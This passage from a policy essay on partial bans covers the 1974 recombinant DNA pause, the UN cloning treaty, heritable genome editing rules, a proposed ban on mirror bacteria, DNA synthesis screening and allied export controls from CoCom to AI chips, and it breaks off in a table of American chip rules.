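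Berg doubts that the same method would work for editing embryos, where commercial interests and religious convictions are at stake. The timing of the 1974 pause supports him, because investors would have opposed a halt a few years later. Two signatories of the letter, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had invented the main technique. Stanford applied for a patent on it that November, during the pause, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

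Participation in the pause and compliance with it were high, but it probably prevented little harm, since Berg says most scientists now think the experiments were safe all along. The pause also required little sacrifice, because everyone lost the same few months and nobody fell behind a rival.

### How the choice of scope sank a cloning treaty

The birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996 showed that scientists could clone an adult mammal. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against reproductive cloning, which means implanting a cloned embryo to produce a baby. Almost every government opposed reproductive cloning, but governments disagreed about therapeutic cloning, in which scientists make a cloned embryo, take stem cells from it for research or treatment, and destroy it.

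The United States, Costa Rica and dozens of other countries wanted to ban both reproductive and therapeutic cloning. Many of them considered the embryo a human life, and Nigeria's delegate objected to sacrificing one life to serve another. Supporters of the ban also argued that once laboratories could legally make cloned embryos, it would be hard to stop someone from implanting one. Britain, China, India, Singapore and others wanted to keep therapeutic cloning legal. Belgium offered a compromise that would have banned reproductive cloning everywhere and let each state decide whether to ban, suspend or regulate the rest.

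Negotiations for a UN treaty failed because governments that wanted to ban all human cloning and those that wanted to ban only reproductive cloning each preferred no treaty to the other side's version. The first group thought a narrow ban would seem to approve of destroying embryos, while a total ban would have outlawed research that Britain already licensed. In 2003 the UN's legal committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the question. The General Assembly gave up on a treaty and on 8 March 2005 adopted a non-binding declaration instead, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. In it, the Assembly asked governments to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life.

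The vote was a poor measure of opinion on cloned babies, as the session record shows (United Nations, 2005). At least eight of the countries that voted no said they opposed reproductive cloning. Norway, which banned both kinds of cloning at home, voted against the text because it lacked consensus. France and Germany, which had started the process together, voted on opposite sides. Britain's delegate called the declaration weak and said it would not affect British research.

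The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that now has 46 member states, had already avoided this dispute. Its 1998 protocol on cloning forbids creating a "human being" genetically identical to another, but lets each country define "human being" for itself. Countries that disagreed about embryos could therefore sign the same text. Supporters of a total ban at the UN would not accept such vagueness, because protecting embryos was much of what they wanted.

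The failure seems to have done little damage. Cloning was an unreliable way to have a child, since Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Many countries also banned it by national law. The United States still has no federal statute against reproductive cloning, but nobody has shown that they cloned a person there.

### The rules on heritable editing

Most gene editing in medicine is somatic, meaning it changes cells in a patient's body in a way that the patient's children do not inherit. Heritable genome editing alters an embryo, egg or sperm that is then used to start a pregnancy, so the child is born with the change and can pass it on. Scientists can also edit embryos in a laboratory without implanting them. Most governments that forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, egg or sperm have no rule against the laboratory work, so their ban is partial and applies only to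 the later stage.

The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997 is the only binding international treaty on the subject. It allows changes to the human genome only for medical purposes, and only if they don't aim to alter the genome of descendants. Most EU countries have ratified it, according to The Regulatory Review's *Editing the Human Genome* (2024), but Germany and Britain never signed. Germany thought it protected embryos too little and Britain thought it restricted research too much, though both ban heritable editing in their own laws.

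The widest survey of national rules, *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020), covered 106 countries and found relevant documents in 96.

| | Starting a pregnancy | Laboratory work only |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 19 |
| Prohibited with possible exceptions | 5 | 4 |
| Explicitly permitted | 0 | 11 |
| Unclear, silent or no documents | 31 | 72 |

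Darnovsky's organisation, which campaigns against heritable editing, concluded that a global agreement "could be within reach" (Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*). The survey's figures support this less than they appear to, because they include guidelines and professional codes as well as laws. Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021) told a critic in *Response to Levrier* that they classified the texts without examining each one's national context. The survey therefore counts a country with an unenforced guideline the same as one with a criminal penalty.

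### He Jiankui and the Chinese response

China was in the second group when He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced in November 2018 that he had edited the embryos of twin girls. Because their father had HIV, he had tried to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The medical case was poor, since fertility clinics could already prevent a father from passing on HIV. A third edited child was born the next year.

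Chinese guidelines from 2003 forbade implanting altered embryos but set no criminal penalty, so prosecutors charged He Jiankui with practising medicine illegally. In December 2019, a court sentenced him to three years in prison. Zou, Li and Tao (2025) recount in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* that China then made implanting an edited embryo a crime. They also report that the ethics committee meant to review his project had not followed the regulations.

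Japan also relied on guidelines in 2018 and took longer to replace them. On 17 July 2026, its parliament banned implanting edited embryos in people or animals (Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026)). The law also covers embryos made from eggs or sperm that scientists derived from stem cells.

| Country | Main rule against pregnancies | Longest prison term | Laboratory editing |
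|---|---|---|---|
| China | Criminal Law, amended in 2021 | 7 years | Allowed for up to 14 days |
| Japan | Law of July 2026 | 10 years | Allowed after a 60-day wait |
| Britain | Act of 1990, amended in 2008 | 10 years | Allowed under licence for up to 14 days |
| Germany | Embryo Protection Act of 1990 | 5 years | Forbidden |
| Canada | Assisted Human Reproduction Act of 2004 | 10 years | Forbidden |
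| United States | Clause in the annual spending bill | None specific | Allowed in most states without federal money |

The American rule is the most fragile of these because Congress must renew it every year. A clinical trial needs the consent of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and can normally begin 30 days after the agency receives an application unless the agency objects. The clause forbids the FDA to acknowledge any application involving a heritable change and treats the application as never received, so the 30 days never start. Congress has kept the clause in place since fiscal 2016. Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019) reported that a House subcommittee left it out that year and the full committee restored it.

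### Calls for a moratorium

After He's announcement, a group of prominent scientists, including two pioneers of CRISPR editing, called on governments to declare a moratorium of perhaps five years, but governments did not agree to one. The World Health Organization published a voluntary framework in 2021 that was due for review within three years, but no review had appeared by the end of 2025, according to *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework*.

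In May 2025 three organisations of gene and cell therapy researchers and companies asked for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable human genome editing. They argued that it was unsafe and that patients had better alternatives. Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) proposes measures including stronger laws, no funding or academic credit for people who break the rules, and restricted access to equipment and materials. Unlike the scientists at Asilomar, who had stopped their own experiments, these organisations were asking other people to stop. They mostly work on somatic therapies, which a scandal over edited babies could discredit.

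Other companies were already pursuing embryo editing. In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) about her company Manhattan Project, later Manhattan Genomics, the first to announce publicly that it planned to edit embryos for pregnancies. It closed in March 2026, and Tie founded Origin Genomics, which wants to correct genes that cause severe inherited diseases. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes two more companies. Preventive, whose investors include the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, says it is studying whether editing can safely prevent disease. Bootstrap Bio advertises the prospect of smarter children.

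### Law, norms or weak demand

Law cannot explain all of the restraint. About 30 of the surveyed countries had no clear ban, and neither did some of the roughly 90 countries outside the survey, yet no births have been confirmed in any of them. The births that did happen were in China, which had a written rule against them.

Scientific norms did more, because few people know how to edit human embryos and most of them depend on universities, journals and grants. After He Jiankui lost his career and was imprisoned, others had an obvious reason to be careful. But the norm did not stop He, and several foreign scientists who knew of his plans said nothing in public. The norm has also loosened. Zou and colleagues note that in 2021 the main society of stem cell researchers moved heritable editing from "prohibited" to "currently not permitted".

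Weak demand probably mattered most. If two parents each carry one faulty copy of a gene that causes disease only in people with two, on average a quarter of their embryos will have the disease. A clinic can test the embryos and implant a healthy one. If the couple has five embryos, the chance that all five are affected is (1/4)⁵, about one in a thousand. Editing improves on testing mainly when every embryo will be affected, for example because both parents have the disease. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders, cited by Undark, estimated that this applies to fewer than a dozen American births a year. Up to 200 couples in India may be in this position because of one blood disorder, and possibly thousands in sub-Saharan Africa because of sickle cell disease.

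Editing is also still unreliable, often changing some of an embryo's cells and missing others. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so it can't be sure about the rest. Newer methods make fewer mistakes, but a chemistry news report was headlined "Base editing in human embryos fixes some mutations and creates others". ISCT, one of the three organisations behind the moratorium call, listed the report in June 2026.

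In the first section's inequality, then, the gain from breaking this ban has been small, so modest penalties have been enough. The companies' efforts to change or avoid the law show that it still constrains them. Manhattan Genomics campaigned to change the American spending clause, and Preventive has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Tie has suggested getting around the federal rules through state "Right to Try" laws, which let some patients use unapproved treatments, though those laws probably wouldn't cover an embryo (Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*).

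### What rising demand would test

Demand for edited embryos could grow in two ways. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* points out that somatic gene therapy keeps people with inherited diseases alive and well enough to have children, but they can still pass on the mutation. This would increase demand slowly, while interest in enhancement could increase it much faster. Max Berry, a co-founder of the biotechnology company Nucleostream, told a 2025 meeting in Berkeley that there was no real benefit in editing out disease and that most people in the room wanted smarter babies. No one can edit embryos for intelligence now, because it depends on a very large number of genes with tiny effects. If it became possible, parents who disliked the idea might still feel they had to keep up with others.

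National laws are weakest when people can travel abroad for a banned procedure. The American clause also blocks mitochondrial replacement, which swaps a few of the mother's genes for a donor's to prevent certain diseases. In 2015, shortly before Congress first passed the clause, the New York fertility doctor John Zhang avoided American regulators by having such an embryo transferred in Mexico. Britain legalised the technique the same year. A clinic abroad could do the same with edited embryos, as Berry suggested. Governments could punish their own citizens for using such a clinic, but they would have to find out first. He Jiankui wanted recognition and announced his work, whereas a family that paid for an edited child would have good reason to keep quiet.

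Private companies and institutes can use licences to restrict embryo editing across borders, at least where their patents apply. The Broad Institute, which licenses some of the most precise editing tools, told Undark that its written licences prohibit using them for heritable changes. This gives only partial control, because patents expire and a clinic willing to break the law might also ignore a licence.

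The legal scholar Gary Marchant notes in *Global Governance of Human Genome Editing* (2021) that all nations oppose heritable editing for now, but he expects them to diverge if it proves safe and effective. South Africa's 2024 guidelines are already more encouraging in tone than other countries' guidelines, according to Zou and colleagues. The three organisations said the safety research would take much more than a decade, but Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who later became an adviser to Preventive, said in June 2025 that the technique was three to five years from being ready for patients. If she is right, governments that adopted the ten-year moratorium would spend at least half of it blocking a treatment that was ready for patients.

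## Mirror bacteria and the control of synthetic DNA

Editing an embryo mainly puts one child and that child's descendants at risk, but two other candidates for a partial ban in synthetic biology involve organisms that could endanger everyone. One proposal would forbid mirror bacteria, which nobody has made yet, and the other would control synthetic DNA, an input that laboratories order every day.

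### Mirror-image life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of hands. Chemists call this property chirality, or handedness (Cara, 2026, *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*). Living things nearly always use only one form. Their proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and their DNA contains right-handed sugars. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would have the opposite handedness.

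In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that a mirror bacterium could escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, and would often fail to recognise reversed ones. For example, to make antibodies the body usually has to cut a microbe's proteins into pieces and show them to immune cells, but the enzymes that cut them work poorly on mirror proteins. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check would probably also struggle against a mirror bacterium, so it might spread through soil and water with little to stop it.

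Nobody can fully test this without making a mirror bacterium, so the scientists reasoned from experiments with mirror molecules and from the severe infections in patients who lack parts of the immune system. A mirror bacterium might have trouble feeding itself, because most of the sugars and proteins around it would have the wrong handedness. The scientists thought it could live on nutrients that have no handedness, but how well it would grow is uncertain.

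They judged mirror bacteria to be at least a decade away. The Carnegie Endowment gave the same minimum in 2025 and added that a concentrated effort could shorten it. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) puts the range at ten to 30 years. Chemists have already made some mirror parts, including enzymes, according to a March 2026 finding by the UN's scientific advisory board quoted in BBC Science Focus.

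### From a warning to a funding rule

Some of the scientists who issued the warning had wanted to make mirror cells themselves, including the lead author, Kate Adamala, who had worked on the first steps towards one before giving it up. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, members of the group call themselves "passionate defenders" of free research who seldom ask for a ban. They are proposing a moratorium with no set end date, to be lifted if compelling evidence shows that mirror bacteria are safe.

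More than 150 experts discussed the danger of mirror life at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025, according to Particle.news' *Scientists Renew Push to Ban 'Mirror Life' Research After New Warning*. Scientists met again in Manchester that September. The same year, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror life. In March 2026 the UN's advisory board called for a global forum to clarify red lines, according to ECOticias, but none of these bodies can bind a government.

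In July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* barred federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. The ban appears only in footnotes, and the policy doesn't define a mirror organism. No government had yet passed a law against the research, according to a Chinese news feature that Huxiu republished in September. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids mirror bacteria only as weapons.

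### Where to draw the line

Most proposals would allow mirror molecules and forbid mirror cells that can reproduce. Molecules can't multiply, so an accident with them would stay small. Mirror peptides and proteins seem to last longer in the body and provoke fewer immune reactions, according to BBC Science Focus, which could make them useful as drugs.

It is harder to decide what to do about the steps leading to a mirror cell. A ban on the finished cell alone would let laboratories develop all its parts, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country do most of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb. Some scientists therefore want research to stop before anyone builds the most complex parts. Others object that these parts could make mirror drugs much easier to produce. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 against halting research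 on mirror molecules.

A broader objection is that scientists have raised this kind of alarm before. *Mirror Life: Through the Looking Glass of Biology* reports the view of a critic named Titus that warnings about recombinant DNA, genetically modified crops and synthetic cells led to calls for bans, but the technologies then brought benefits without the predicted disasters. The essay concludes that banning mirror research outright would confuse a speculative future with the present. But most supporters of a ban don't want to stop all mirror research, so the two sides disagree less than it seems. The comparison with recombinant DNA is also imperfect, because scientists could try those experiments in stages, under containment, while the first mirror bacterium to escape might be impossible to recall.

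Few people would lose much from a ban on mirror cells. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* (Rigouts and Becker, 2026) lists hoped-for uses such as more stable medicines and long-term information storage. Mirror bacteria could also make mirror drugs cheaply, but chemists can already make small amounts without them. No company sells a product that depends on mirror cells, and no army has made plans that rely on them. The Carnegie Endowment contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage and already existed when experts warned about them.

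In the first section's inequality, the gain from cheating, G, is therefore small. If G is 1 instead of 10 and the penalty S stays at 20, the chance of discovery only has to exceed one in 20 to deter cheating, even if nobody would respond by making mirror bacteria too. The few laboratories that might make a mirror cell also depend on grants and journals, so funders and editors can enforce much of the restraint for now. Laws will matter more as the techniques get cheaper and spread to people who need no grant. But the inequality applies to people who weigh gains against penalties, so deterrence offers little protection against someone who wants a catastrophe or a scientist who is sure that the warnings are wrong. One violation could also defeat the purpose of a ban, which was not true of the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests.

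### Research a government refuses to fund

The July policy mainly concerns ordinary pathogens. It ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful, for example by helping it spread or resist treatment. Research that might have this effect can still get federal funding if an independent panel finds that it falls outside the definition. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier American rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new policy is based on the likely consequences of the research.

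A government can restrict research quickly by refusing to fund it, because this doesn't require a new law. Funding rules can also restrict research abroad. American grants helped pay for the Dutch experiments that made H5N1 influenza more contagious, so an American funding rule could have applied to them. But a government has much less influence over research it doesn't fund.

| Where the research takes place | What the July 2026 policy does |
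|---|---|
| Any project with federal money | Forbids dangerous gain-of-function work |
| Privately funded project at an institution that takes federal life-science money | Requires an annual report and encourages the institution to stop such work |
| American company or laboratory with no federal money | Encourages similar oversight and warns that refusing may affect future funding |
| Foreign laboratory with no American money | Encourages a halt but has no means of requiring one |

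An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and up to five years of future life-science funding. This penalty is severe for a university but not for a private company that has never applied for a grant. The policy says that stopping all of this research would take further legislation. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that no overarching federal law sets enforceable penalties for unsafe laboratory practices. The main exception is a programme that covers only certain pathogens and toxins.

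The policy may also stop research that it should allow. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, told reporters that it could be too loose or too strict, according to Huxiu. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought it would discourage all research on infectious disease. The government had suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The projects were to stay suspended while agencies wrote detailed guidance. Other experts worry that the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks (Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026)).

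Funding bans can also be short-lived. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for certain experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses, then ended the pause in December 2017. A future administration could reverse the current policy just as easily. These drawbacks are easier to accept for mirror bacteria, because the research has few defenders and most of the people able to do it work at universities.

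### How suppliers screen orders

The danger of selling made-to-order DNA became obvious in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that private groups had developed screening software for suppliers by the mid-2000s.

To screen an order, the supplier compares the ordered sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checks whether the customer is a genuine laboratory with a plausible need. Staff review doubtful orders and then fill, delay or refuse them. A record of past orders lets investigators trace a dangerous sequence to its buyer, which may deter misuse.

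Several suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed to screen orders voluntarily. The newsletter ChinaTalk reports that companies with about 80% of the world's synthesis capacity now do so. That figure overstates the protection because it measures capacity, not the number of companies. If four large companies with 80% of capacity screened orders and 16 small ones with the rest did not, four-fifths of the companies would be unscreened suppliers.

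IFP, a Washington think tank, argues that two decades of voluntary measures have not achieved enough coverage, citing repeated tests in which suppliers' screening was absent or poor. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) set a more demanding target: by 2030, more than 80% of companies should screen both orders and customers. They also want governments to avoid revealing which suppliers are weak, because a public list could help people seeking to misuse synthetic DNA. This makes enforcement harder than in most treaties, where members can publicly shame a violator.

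Nobody knows how many attacks screening has prevented. No one is known to have attacked people with a pathogen made from synthetic DNA, but that could be because screening deterred attackers or because nobody planned an attack.

### Screening becomes law, slowly

The American government first made screening a condition of federal research funding. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which the White House released that April, required scientists with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened orders. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they finished 15 months late.

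The replacement came out on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes it as stronger than the old framework. Federally funded scientists will have to buy from certified suppliers, which must check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software and the suppliers, whereas suppliers vouched for themselves under the old framework. A single researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

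The new policy still doesn't cover buyers without federal money. Suppliers that sell to both federally funded and other buyers may decide to screen everyone, but those with no federally funded customers have little reason to pay for screening. Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer, warns in 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, that NIST may also lack the money for its new duties.

Only Congress can extend the requirement to everyone. Unless the current Congress passes a bill by early January, any bill would have to start again in the new one. A Senate bill by Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require screening by all suppliers that sell to American customers, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. Two House members introduced a narrower version on 31 August 2026, and it went to committee (PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026)). California has also considered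 a bill, but The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* argues for a single federal standard because differing state rules would be hard to administer.

The bills have unusually wide support. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). The signatories noted that AI systems now outperform PhD virologists on questions about laboratory procedures. They called the evidence on how this affects current threats "genuinely mixed" and said the case for screening doesn't depend on it.

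Executives of several DNA manufacturers signed too. Their companies already pay for screening and compete with others that don't, so a law requiring it would remove a disadvantage. American chemical manufacturers had a similar commercial reason to support the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed binding screening duties as part of its Biotech Act, which needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states. Britain published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in October 2024. China has no mandatory national system, according to ChinaTalk. Its Biosecurity Law requires authorities to monitor materials and equipment that terrorists could use for biological weapons, which could support a screening rule but doesn't explicitly establish one.

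### Cooperation with China

A Western agreement would leave out the roughly 34% of the world's DNA suppliers that ChinaTalk counts in China. Two of the largest Chinese suppliers, BGI and GenScript, have joined the voluntary consortium. The Chinese government has its own reason to act, since it doesn't want another pandemic to start in China. Chinese AI developers release many of their models for anyone to download and modify, which makes safeguards in the models less reliable and a check on physical DNA more valuable.

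ChinaTalk argues that the two governments could make progress without trusting each other. Unlike most arms control, screening DNA orders at home makes a country safer whatever its rival does, so each government could require screening and publish evidence that its suppliers comply. They could start by agreeing on which orders to screen and reporting how much of the market the screening covers.

This is persuasive for domestic screening. Telling each other about suspicious orders would be harder, because China is reluctant to reveal biological security problems. The two governments are also cooperating less on research. Huxiu reports that the American policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for researchers in China. ChinaTalk recommends keeping the subject out of the Biological Weapons Convention, where disputes about verification have blocked agreement for decades. That seems sensible as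 a first step, though a deal between two countries would not bind suppliers elsewhere.

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to screening. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, estimates that every pound Britain spent on screening would avert £3.50 in losses, according to ChinaTalk. The estimate depends heavily on how likely an attack is, which nobody knows well. Even a slow check would hardly delay most projects, since ordering DNA takes days and developing a drug takes years.

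### What the supplier countries could enforce

Many of the main supplier countries already coordinate their exports through the Australia Group. Fifteen countries formed it in 1985, after Iraq had used ordinary commercial suppliers to build its chemical arsenal. Its members are now the European Union and 42 countries, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and India, but not China or Russia. They keep common lists of chemicals, pathogens and equipment that their companies need a licence to export. If one member refuses a sale, the others agree not to approve essentially the same sale without first consulting that member.

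The Australia Group's lists already cover some genetic material from dangerous pathogens and some automated DNA synthesisers. But the group has no treaty and no inspectors, and export licences don't cover sales within a country. The group could add materials for making mirror organisms to its lists. In *Will mirror reagents or products be added to the Australia Group* (2025), the RAND Forecasting Initiative asks forecasters whether the group's lists or certain national lists will include them by the end of 2032. China's absence from the group would weaken such a listing, since Chinese laboratories are among the leaders in mirror molecules.

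A coalition could do more by using its buying power. If the United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan admitted only suppliers that screened every order, foreign companies would have to screen or lose those customers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that access to the American market alone could spread screening worldwide without a treaty. This would probably work on large exporters, but it would have little effect on a company that sells only in its own country, unless its government joined.

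Compliance would be easier to check than in most arms control agreements. A regulator can send a supplier test orders, as NIST plans to do, and see whether it screens them, without inspecting a military site or revealing intelligence. A supplier that skips screening saves only a small amount on each order, so a moderate fine or the loss of a large market would usually cost it more. Under the inequality, governments could therefore make companies comply with this ban.

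Preventing every dangerous purchase is much harder. Chip controls can work despite some smuggling, but one dangerous DNA order may be enough to do harm. DNA synthesis is also decades old and has many suppliers, so a coalition has less control over it than over advanced chips. Screening can make a biological attack harder to carry out and easier to trace, but Gronvall calls it one measure among many and also wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals.

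Benchtop synthesisers could weaken the chokepoint further, because they let a laboratory print DNA without ordering it from a supplier. The November policy requires certified manufacturers to build machines that print only what an approved screening system has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. If the other countries that make these machines adopted the same rule, most new ones could have the safeguard, but those already in laboratories would not. The American policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy back the older machines or offer replacements.

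## Allied export controls from the Cold War to AI chips

Export controls let allies deny a technology to outsiders while they continue to develop and use it themselves. By contrast, a government that requires suppliers to screen DNA orders also restricts its own laboratories. Western governments used export controls against the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, mainly on computers, electronics and machine tools. Since 2022, the United States and a few partners have used them against China on the chips that run AI.

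A government that accepts a ban can hope its rivals will hold back too, and it risks losing that restraint if it cheats. The target of an export control has promised nothing and gets nothing in return, so it has every reason to smuggle the technology, copy it or invent a substitute. The coalition therefore has to deter its own companies and the middlemen they sell to, who profit from each sale. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is in a stronger position because most of its customers have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Export controls also do nothing about dangers from the members' own use of the technology.

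### CoCom

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began in 1949 and eventually had 17 members: Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. It met in Paris and kept lists of weapons, nuclear items and dual-use goods that members would not freely sell to communist countries. All members had to agree before an item went on a list, and any member could veto another's request for an exception. But CoCom had no treaty and no inspectors. Each government applied the lists under its own law, and ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* notes that only the United States controlled re-exports, meaning sales of its goods from one foreign country to another.

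The National Academies describe how the United States led its allies by persuasion and pressure, and often acted without them. In the early 1950s Western Europe relied on American aid, and a 1951 law let the United States cut off aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. That threat weakened as Europe recovered. In 1957 Britain stopped applying the stricter rules that the allies had set for China, and most of the others followed. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from using American technology in a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy backed their companies, and Reagan gave up within five months.

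CoCom's best-known failure came in the early 1980s, when Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company half-owned by Toshiba, sold a Leningrad shipyard computer-controlled milling machines that could shape large, smooth propellers for quieter submarines. The Norwegian state company Kongsberg supplied the computers and software to run the machines. Toshiba Machine's export papers described a simpler model that didn't need CoCom's approval.

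King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg case* reports conflicting accounts of how the sale came to light. In one, an employee of a trading company tried to blackmail his colleagues and Toshiba Machine over it, and eventually told CoCom. The main deal was worth about $17 million. A Japanese court fined Toshiba Machine two million yen, then about $16,000, and gave two of its managers suspended sentences. With a penalty that small, the company would have had reason to make the sale even if it had been certain of being caught.

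*The Return of Export Controls* reports that a 1988 American law created sanctions for foreign companies that broke CoCom's rules. The law also punished Toshiba and Kongsberg, though less severely than Congress had first intended. Japan lengthened its maximum prison sentence for illegal exports. It is still unclear how much damage the sale did, because Soviet submarines had started to become quieter before the machines arrived.

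CoCom's overall effect is just as hard to measure. American intelligence agencies estimated in 1985 that the Soviet Union was four to six years behind the West in microelectronics, down from ten to twelve in the mid-1970s, and attributed much of the improvement to technology it had bought or stolen. This suggests that a lot of technology got past the controls. The remaining gap may be partly due to the controls, but a planned economy would probably have trailed in electronics anyway.

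Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023), in *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*, reviewed controls during and after the Cold War. They found that denying a technology slowed determined buyers but rarely stopped them, and encouraged them to develop their own. Cooperative arrangements, such as those for nuclear technology, were weaker than some governments wanted but more stable and successful.

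CoCom also had an advantage that chip controls lack. Jamestown Foundation's *Can export controls win a new Cold War?* points out that the West traded little with the communist countries, so it could manage without some of that trade. China, by contrast, is part of the supply chains of nearly every country that might join a coalition against it.

CoCom closed in March 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later. Wassenaar now has 42 members and keeps similar control lists, but members cannot veto each other's sales. They only tell each other about certain sales and refusals, usually afterwards. CoCom's members had agreed on which countries to restrict, whereas Wassenaar names no target and includes Russia. Changes to the lists need consensus, and Wasil and colleagues note that Russia has been accused of blocking updates. Some members have responded by adding new controls,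 for example on quantum computers, to their own laws without waiting for the group to agree.

### Who controls the supply of AI chips

Making a leading AI chip takes companies in several countries, and at some steps only one or a few can do the work.

| Step | Leading companies | Governments with control |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design and design software | Nvidia, AMD, Synopsys, Cadence | United States |
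| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Other chipmaking equipment | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
| Manufacture | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

Lithography machines use light to print circuits onto silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML makes machines that use it. TSMC uses these machines to make nearly all the leading AI chips, including Nvidia's. High-bandwidth memory sits next to the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it computing.

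China can do all of these steps, but less well. Somala and Bye (2026) explain in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that SMIC, which makes chips for the Chinese company Huawei, can't pack transistors as densely as TSMC because it can't buy the best lithography machines. They don't expect Chinese versions of those machines until after 2030. The governments of the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, with help from Japan on equipment, could therefore keep a rival well behind the frontier in AI hardware.

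The American government can also control suppliers in other countries. Under its foreign direct product rule, certain goods made abroad with American technology or software need an American licence, and every advanced chip factory uses some of both. In 2020 the United States used this rule to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei.

### American rules since 2022

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to sell China chips above a set level of performance and the equipment to make them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the long-term aim as limiting the computing power Chinese companies can get for frontier AI. BIS is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls.

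Nvidia responded by designing slightly weaker chips that stayed under the limits. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China in 2024, most of them these weaker versions. The United States had already lowered the limits once, in October 2023. That year it also restricted more types of equipment and extended the equipment rules to 21 other countries under an American arms embargo, according to *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*.

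The Netherlands and Japan took longer to join. Under American pressure, the Dutch government had refused since 2019 to license ASML's most advanced machines for export to China, but Chinese factories could still buy older machines, which can make fairly advanced chips with more effort and defects. American toolmakers complained that foreign rivals would take the business they had lost. In January 2023 the three governments reached an understanding that they never published. Japan's new rules took effect that July and the Dutch ones in September, with a further restriction in January 2024. Chinese customers used the delay to stock up, and their share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third.

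American policy has since gone back and forth.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences worldwide, in tiers | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for China, needed a licence | Tighter |
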